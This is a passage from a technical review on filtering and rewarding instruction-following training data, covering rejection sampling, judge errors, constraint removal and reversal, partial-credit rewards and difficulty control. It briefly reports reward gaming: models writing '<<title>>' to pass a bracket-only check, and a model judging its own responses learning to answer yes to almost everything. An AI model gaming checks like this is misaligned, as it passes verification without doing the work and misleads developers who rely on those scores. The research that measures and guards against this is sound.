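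Other instructions are too vague to judge consistently. For SEQUOR, Canaverde and colleagues removed subjective constraints such as "Write a creative response", and they kept a constraint for a task only if a judge confirmed that the task allowed it. They also left out all constraints on what a response should be about, partly because these were harder to extract from conversations and not because they were flawed.

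The judge may also have rejected a correct candidate response, which happens more often on hard problems.

Several recent projects therefore remove unsolved tasks on purpose. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, had a weaker and a stronger model attempt each reasoning problem 16 times. They discarded problems that the stronger model never solved, because these were often ambiguous, mislabelled or unsuitable for training. They also discarded problems that the weaker model solved at least 15 times. These filters, along with further rules for mathematics and science, reduced the dataset from 209,600 problems to 91,900, and its science portion from 31,700 to 3,600. The published totals don't separate the problems removed as too easy from those removed as unsolved.

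In these results, filtering by difficulty improved performance in the subject the model trained on but harmed transfer to other subjects.

*SlimSearcher* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to search the web, gives the model four attempts at each question and keeps the questions that the model solves at least once but not every time. The researchers wanted to exclude "impossible tasks that might introduce noise", but four attempts are too few to identify them. A model that solves a question 10% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all four attempts. With 16 attempts, the chance of failing them all drops to 19%.

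Reinforcement learning gives another reason to drop unsolved tasks, even those without defects. Many methods compare each response's reward with the average for the same task. If every response fails, all the rewards equal the average and the model learns nothing from the task. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such method, DAPO, removes tasks on which all responses succeeded or all failed. The primer stresses that a task's difficulty is not fixed. The same problem can be out of reach for one model, useful for a second and too easy for a third, so a difficulty estimate should come with its date, the model and the number of attempts.

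### Telling a hard instruction from a defective one

How suspicious developers should be of an unsolved instruction depends on how good the model is. Let *d* be the share of instructions that are defective, and suppose that no response to a defective instruction ever passes. If sound instructions have yield *Y*, the share of unsolved instructions that are defective is

$$\frac{d}{d + (1-d)(1-Y)}$$

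If *d* is 5% and a model meets each of four constraints 80% of the time, about 78% of the instructions it fails to solve in eight attempts are defective. For a model that meets each constraint 40% of the time, only 6% are defective. Discarding unsolved instructions therefore makes sense with a strong model, but with a weak one it mostly removes sound instructions.

A single correct response proves that an instruction is possible. If the model in training can't produce one, a stronger model might. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) build the proof before any model attempts the task. Their tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, are for agents that operate a computer. One agent prepares the starting state and a finished state in which the task is done. A second agent, which can't see how the first one worked, writes a program that checks for success. The researchers keep a task only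 if the program distinguishes the two states. Several language models then vote on whether the task is clear and workable, and another model attempts it. Of the 32,112 tasks in the final dataset, 45% are labelled hard, so the process did not leave only easy ones. However, it would still remove a sound task that the last model couldn't complete.

When no correct response is available, the answers to the individual verification questions can help, and the filter already collects them.

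| Pattern among the candidates | Likely explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Different constraints fail in different candidates | The instruction is hard but possible | Sample more, or try a stronger model |
| Two constraints each often hold, but never together | They contradict each other | Drop one and sample again |
| One question gets a no every time | The model lacks the skill, the constraint is impossible, or the question or judge is wrong | Have a person write or find a response that should pass |
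| The same response gets a yes and a no on repeated scoring | The constraint is ambiguous | Ask several people, or reword it |

Contradictions should be fairly easy to spot with enough candidates. If two constraints each hold in half of 64 responses, about 16 responses would satisfy both by chance. Finding none would be strong evidence of a conflict, because compatible constraints rarely interfere with each other. Among the 601 pairs that Vasileva measured, only one had a negative correlation, and it was weak (−0.055).

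Comparing models can reveal a wrong answer key or a faulty question. Cheng and colleagues discarded problems that a weaker model solved more often than a stronger one, because they found the recorded answers were often wrong. They suspect that the weaker model had memorised the mistakes.

Whether a model refuses an instruction is much less informative. In Vasileva's tests, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the possible instructions they failed, while the Llama models refused fewer than 1%.

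Developers can test the filter by planting impossible instructions. Vasileva included 444, such as one that required the word "telephone" and banned the letter *e*. No model's response passed all the checks on any of them, as expected when programs do the checking. If a judge did the checking instead, any pass would be false and would show that contradictory instructions can reach the training set.

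The most direct check is to have people read a random sample of the instructions the filter removed. If 10 out of 100 were defective, the share among all removed instructions would probably be between 5% and 18%, and most of them would be genuine hard cases.

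## How can hard cases be kept in the data?

Hard instructions drop out of the data because a fixed number of sampled responses seldom includes one that passes verification. Developers can sample more responses for these instructions, edit an instruction to match a response, reward responses for the constraints they meet, or control difficulty while writing the instructions. Some of these remedies keep an instruction in the data without teaching the model to meet the constraint that made it hard.

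### Sampling more for hard instructions

Tong and colleagues, who found that MetaMathQA had lost half of its hardest problems, proposed a remedy in the same 2024 paper. Their method, difficulty-aware rejection tuning (DART), gives each mathematics problem a target number of correct responses instead of a fixed number of attempts. It has two versions:

- The equal scheme samples until every problem has 40 correct responses.
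- The proportional scheme raises the target with difficulty, which it measures as the share of incorrect responses in a batch of samples. The hardest problems get 192 correct responses, and every problem gets at least one.

Both schemes stop after a maximum number of attempts and keep any correct responses they have found. Without this limit, sampling could go on forever for a problem with a wrong answer key.

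The researchers compared both schemes with ordinary rejection sampling, using about 590,000 examples in each case. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL wrote all the responses.

| Model trained | MATH: ordinary | MATH: equal | MATH: proportional | Six benchmarks: ordinary | Six benchmarks: equal | Six benchmarks: proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 38.7 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 39.7 | 45.3 | 46.6 | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 |
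| DeepSeekMath-7B | 53.0 | 52.9 | 53.6 | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 53.1 | 54.9 | 56.1 | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 |

The two weaker models gained 5 to 7 points on MATH, while the other two gained at most 3. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems, so they needed new problems more than new responses. The proportional scheme also lowered every model's score on the easier GSM8K problems by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

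When the researchers added a single correct response for each hard problem where ordinary sampling had found none, MATH scores barely improved. A filter could therefore have a yield near 100% and still provide too few hard examples.

The main drawback is the amount of sampling required. In the equal scheme, over 90% of problems reached their target with a cap of 2,048 attempts per problem and a total of about 5 million attempts. The proportional scheme needed a cap of at least 8,000 and over 15 million attempts to do the same. The researchers sampled about 150 million responses, which took about 160 days of computing on one Nvidia A100 GPU. They think a less complete dataset might have worked almost as well.

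Sampling for a checklist filter would take more work because a judge has to check every attempt. If a response passes with probability *s*, collecting *k* passing responses takes *k*/*s* attempts on average. If an instruction has four constraints and the model independently meets each one 40% of the time, collecting 40 passing responses would take about 1,560 attempts, compared with 98 if the model met each one 80% of the time.

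Sampling more for hard instructions also makes the judge's mistakes matter more. With the error rates from the earlier purity example (20% false passes and 10% false fails), sampling for the harder instruction would reach 40 accepted responses after about 184 attempts, but only about 4 of the 40 would be good. Sampling for an impossible instruction would also reach 40, after about 200 attempts, with no good responses at all. This approach therefore needs a judge with a very low false pass rate.

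*IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test with instructions, which was less encouraging. The researchers sampled 64 responses to each instruction from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then used them to train the same model.

| Training | IFEval, strict prompt-level | Instructions that could be used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6 | – |
| Rejection sampling and SFT | 72.1 | 40% |
| DPO | 71.5 | 20% |
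| DPO in eight rounds of eight responses | 72.6 | 18% |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.7 | – |

Even with 64 attempts each, about 60% of the instructions had no correct response. About another 20% could be used for SFT but not for DPO, which implies that all 64 of their responses passed. This fits Vasileva's finding that repeated attempts at an instruction tend to succeed or fail together.

The test shows that a large sampling budget does not guarantee usable data, and that reinforcement learning can succeed on instructions where filtering brings no benefit. It doesn't show how DART itself would perform, because every instruction received the same number of attempts. The dataset was also small, with 3,625 training instructions.

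### Removing the constraints that a response failed

Developers can also edit the instruction. In the Shakespeare example, candidate B lists ten Chinese books in modern English. If a developer removes "In Shakespeare's tone", B becomes a correct response to "Recommend me ten Chinese books."

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RECAST*, use removal to build instructions with many constraints. They start with 30,000 existing instructions and responses and do the following:

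1. Programs and a language model propose constraints based on each response.
2. A judge drops any proposed constraint that the response fails.
3. Language models add suitable constraints from the remaining ones to the instruction.
4. Four models write new responses to the longer instruction and vote for the best.

Suppose the process starts with the instruction "Recommend me ten Chinese books" and candidate B. A model might propose requiring a numbered list, modern English and only living authors. If B includes a classic novel, the judge drops the living-authors constraint, and the other two go into the instruction.

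The final instructions have 13.4 constraints on average, and the whole dataset cost about $175 to build. However, the last step replaces the response that the judge checked. The models' votes take the constraints into account, but the winning response may not meet all of them.

Replacing the response seems important, though. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 30.5% on RECAST's own test after training on the full data and 27.0% after training on the original data. It averaged only 18.3% when the researchers improved just the instructions, presumably leaving the original responses in place. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Matching an instruction to an existing response may therefore be a poor way to create training data, even when the two fit.

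On other benchmarks, the full data brought mostly small gains over the original data. Llama-3.1-8B's loose prompt-level score on IFEval rose from 73.9% to 76.3%, and its full satisfaction on FollowBench from 55.4% to 57.1%. Qwen2.5-7B gained 2.7 points on FollowBench but lost 0.6 on IFEval.

A model can't learn a constraint from the training data if filtering has removed it. RECAST also derives its constraints from what ordinary responses already do, so unusual requirements are rare. The least common types that code can check are all lowercase, all capitals and no commas, while length and keyword constraints are among the most common. An instruction with 13 constraints is hard because there are so many, but it may contain few that are hard on their own.

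### Reversing them instead

*Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reverses each constraint that a response fails, so that the response meets every constraint in the new instruction. For example, a 250-word response fails "fewer than 200 words" but meets the reversed constraint, "at least 200 words".

The method, RPO, can use two responses that an ordinary filter can't rank. Candidates B and C both meet two of the three constraints in the Shakespeare request. B is in modern English, while C includes a Japanese book. RPO turns them into two preference pairs:

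| Changed instruction | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend me ten Chinese books, but not in Shakespeare's tone | B, 3 of 3 | C, 1 of 3 |
| In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten books, not all of them Chinese | C, 3 of 3 | B, 1 of 3 |

The model can still learn Shakespeare's tone from the second pair, because C has it and B doesn't. The main advantage of reversal is that the model can learn one hard constraint from a candidate that doesn't meet all the others. Suppose a model meets each of four constraints 40% of the time, independently. Among five candidates, there is only a 12% chance that at least one meets all four. But for any given constraint, there is a 91% chance that some candidates meet it and others don't.

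Training uses the DPO loss with one extra term:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_c)-h(y_r)]-\gamma g\big)$$

Here *g* is the number of constraints on which the two responses differ, and $\gamma$ is a small positive number. After the reversal, *g* is also the pair's margin, so the loss requires a larger gap between responses that differ on more constraints. The shifts *h* use the changed instruction.

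Huang and colleagues tested RPO on Multi-IF and SysBench. SysBench uses 500 five-turn conversations to test whether a model follows standing instructions throughout. These are average scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. KTO learns from single responses labeled good or bad. For KTO's good responses, the researchers removed the failed constraints instead of reversing them.

| Training | SysBench | Multi-IF |
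|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 66.6 |
| DPO with the original instructions | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| KTO with constraints removed | 63.3 | 68.8 |
| RPO without the extra term | 65.5 | 68.1 |
| RPO | 67.1 | 69.2 |

RPO gained 4.6 points over DPO on SysBench and 2.5 on Multi-IF. Without RPO's extra term, the gains shrank to about 3 and 1.5 points, so reversal accounts for at most that much. On Multi-IF, removing constraints and training with KTO worked almost as well as reversing them, although KTO also uses a different loss.

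For the scores in the table, RPO used 20,000 pairs and DPO used 5,000. When both used the same number of pairs, RPO led on SysBench by 3.7 points with 5,000 pairs, 2.1 with 15,000 and 4.6 with 20,000. More data made little difference to DPO, so dataset size doesn't explain RPO's gain.

Reversal also has limits. If no candidate uses Shakespeare's tone, every changed instruction asks for some other tone, and no pair shows the model how to write in Shakespeare's. Huang and colleagues argue that learning a constraint is not fundamentally different from learning its opposite. That may be true of a word limit, but almost any text meets the opposite of "hide a message in the first letters", so learning that opposite does not help the model learn to hide a message.

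The reversed constraints can also be wrong. In a manual check of 500, 89.2% were acceptable, 8.4% were bad and the other 2.4% couldn't be reversed. One bad example changed "Replies must end with an exclamation mark" to "Replies must end with a period", but a reply that ends with a question mark breaks both. Another told the model to criticise users who mention failed attempts, which few people would want it to learn.

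False fails do more damage in RPO than in an ordinary filter. If a judge wrongly marks candidate A as lacking Shakespeare's tone, an ordinary filter discards a good response. RPO keeps the response but pairs it with an instruction to avoid Shakespeare's tone, which A violates.

### Giving partial credit

In reinforcement learning, a response that fails one constraint can still earn a reward for meeting the others. RubricHub also reported better results with reinforcement learning than with filtered SFT. However, some rewards do not make use of hard instructions.

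A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to one instruction and compares their rewards. The advantage of response *i* is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{d}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and *d* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. As with the tasks that DAPO removes, the model learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal.

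Suppose the model has written only candidates B, C and D, where B and C each meet two of the three constraints and D meets one. An all-or-nothing reward gives each candidate 0, so the instruction provides no training signal. Rewarding the share of constraints met gives B and C 2/3 each and D 1/3. The advantages are then about 0.71 for B and C and −1.41 for D.

If the model meets each of four constraints 40% of the time, all eight responses in a group would fail an all-or-nothing test 81% of the time. They would all meet the same number of constraints less than 0.1% of the time.

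But partial credit doesn't guarantee that the model learns the hardest constraint. With *n* constraints, the numerator of the advantage is

$$R_i-\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(s_{ij}-\bar{s}_j\big)$$

where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if response *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{s}_j$ is the share of the group that meets it. If no response meets a constraint, its term is 0 for all of them. The instruction stays in use, but that constraint teaches nothing. A constraint that the model meets 10% of the time would be missing from all eight responses in 43% of groups.

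*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reward with Cohere's Command R7B. A judge answered each question on a generated checklist, and the reward was the share of yes answers. Training raised the IFEval score from 73.9% to 84.2% with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and to 85.0% with GPT-OSS-120B. Training with exact programs instead of a judge reached 88.9%.

Replacing the checklist with one overall verdict gave 80.8% with the smaller judge and 85.6% with the larger one, so checklists helped only with the weaker judge. A checklist both splits up the judging and gives partial credit, so this comparison changes two things at once. IFDecorator partly separates them because it uses an all-or-nothing reward. Replacing its checklist with a single question lowered the IFEval score by 4.3 points, so splitting up the judging can help without partial credit.

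Judge errors shrink the differences between rewards but, on average, don't change their order. With a false pass rate of $a_q$ and a false fail rate of $b_q$ on each question, the expected reward is

$$a_q + (1-a_q-b_q)\times\text{share of constraints met}$$

On responses from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-20B had a false pass rate of 28% and a false fail rate of 13%. At these rates, a perfect response would score 0.87 on average, one that met three of four constraints 0.73, and one that met none 0.28. GPT-OSS-120B had a false pass rate of 29% on these responses, but only 0.7% on SEQUOR's deliberate violations. This difference supports the suspicion that judges miss many more natural mistakes than planted ones, though it may also arise because many IFEval constraints require counting, which judges do badly.

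Partial credit can also teach a model to give incomplete responses. RECAST used the share of constraints met as the reward in a further round of reinforcement learning. Across two models and four difficulty levels, the rate at which responses met every constraint rose in five of the eight cases and fell in three. One possible safeguard is to give a perfect response the full reward and, for all others, multiply the share of constraints met by a scaling factor. Dash and colleagues do this when a model judges itself.

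A model that judges its own responses needs other safeguards too. When Command R7B was both the model in training and the judge, it learned to answer yes to almost everything, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. Training the judge on labelled examples and penalising it for answering yes about failed responses prevented the collapse, but the best score was only 77.0%.

VERIF gives coarser partial credit. Peng and colleagues average two all-or-nothing scores, one for the constraints that code checks and one for those that the judge checks, so the reward can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. A response that misses one judged constraint gets the same judge score as a response that misses five. Even so, training raised a model's strict IFEval score from 68.4% to 84.5%.

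This remedy takes a lot of compute because the judge has to run throughout reinforcement learning. In VERIF, scoring each batch took about 180 seconds on eight GPUs, or 80% of the training time. A smaller judge, trained on the larger one's verdicts, took 120 seconds on one GPU, but the model trained using the smaller judge scored only 80.0% on IFEval.

### Controlling difficulty when writing instructions

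UltraIF makes instructions harder by adding constraints, but the number of constraints is only a rough guide to difficulty. IFDecorator measures difficulty directly. One model adds constraints to an instruction, another writes several responses, and programs and a judge calculate the pass rate. The first model adds more constraints if the rate is above a chosen range, and starts again from the original instruction if it is below.

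This process produces instructions that are hard but possible for the model that attempted them. When Guo and colleagues removed difficulty selection, the IFEval score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning fell from 83.7% to 79.1%. They explain that very hard instructions rarely produce the mix of passes and failures that training needs.

This seems to conflict with DART, where more hard problems improved results. But DART used MATH problems, which have known answers, and kept sampling until it had enough correct responses or reached a high cap. IFDecorator's rejected instructions, by contrast, may include contradictions, and its all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for partial success.

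The gains were often larger on instructions with many constraints. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate of full satisfaction on FollowBench rose by 12.3 points on instructions with five constraints but fell by 2.5 points on those with one.

The range needs to suit the model being trained. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct set the difficulty of these instructions, which may be why the 7-billion-parameter model failed so many of them in all 64 attempts. Replacing every instruction below the range can also hide the loss of hard cases, because the finished dataset may have a high yield even though the hardest versions never reached the filter.

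Added constraints also give a model more ways to take shortcuts. If an instruction asks for a title in double angle brackets, a model can write "<<title>>" and pass a program that checks only the brackets. Guo and colleagues wrote trap instructions to measure how often models do this. A separate judge that checked whether each response met the user's intent reduced the rate from 14.5% to 7.6%.

### What to record

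An overall pass rate doesn't show which instructions a filter removed or which constraints the model still hasn't learned after a remedy. Developers can keep a more detailed record with little extra work, because the filter has already produced most of the information.

| What to record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Yield for each number and type of constraint | Which instructions drop out |
| How often the candidates for an instruction differ on each constraint | Which constraints remain but teach nothing |
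| Number of attempts, and whether sampling reached its cap | Which instructions have too few examples |
| Original and edited instructions | Which constraints a rewrite removed, reversed or simplified |
| The model that made the attempts | Whether the difficulty estimates suit the model in training |

Yield by type is easiest to interpret among instructions with the same number of constraints. Otherwise, a type may appear hard only because it often occurs in long checklists. The same breakdown is useful during training, because a combined average can hide differences between types. In RECAST's reinforcement learning, for example, the average reward for judged constraints rose from 0.411 to 0.445 and then fell back to 0.415, while the share of responses that met all the constraints checked by code rose from 4.8% to 10.9%.

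People should check samples of both accepted and rejected responses. Accepted responses show how much bad data gets through, but a simple random sample may contain few hard cases. If hard instructions make up 16% of the data, a sample of 200 would include only about 32 of them. Taking a separate sample for each number of constraints avoids this.

Reviewing rejected responses shows how much good data the filter loses. If the filter passes 20% of bad responses and rejects 10% of good ones, about 8% of rejected responses would be good when the model meets each of four constraints 80% of the time. When the model meets each only 40% of the time, about 1 in 300 rejected responses would be good, so a random sample would probably miss them. Reviewers can find more of these good responses by starting with those that failed only one question.
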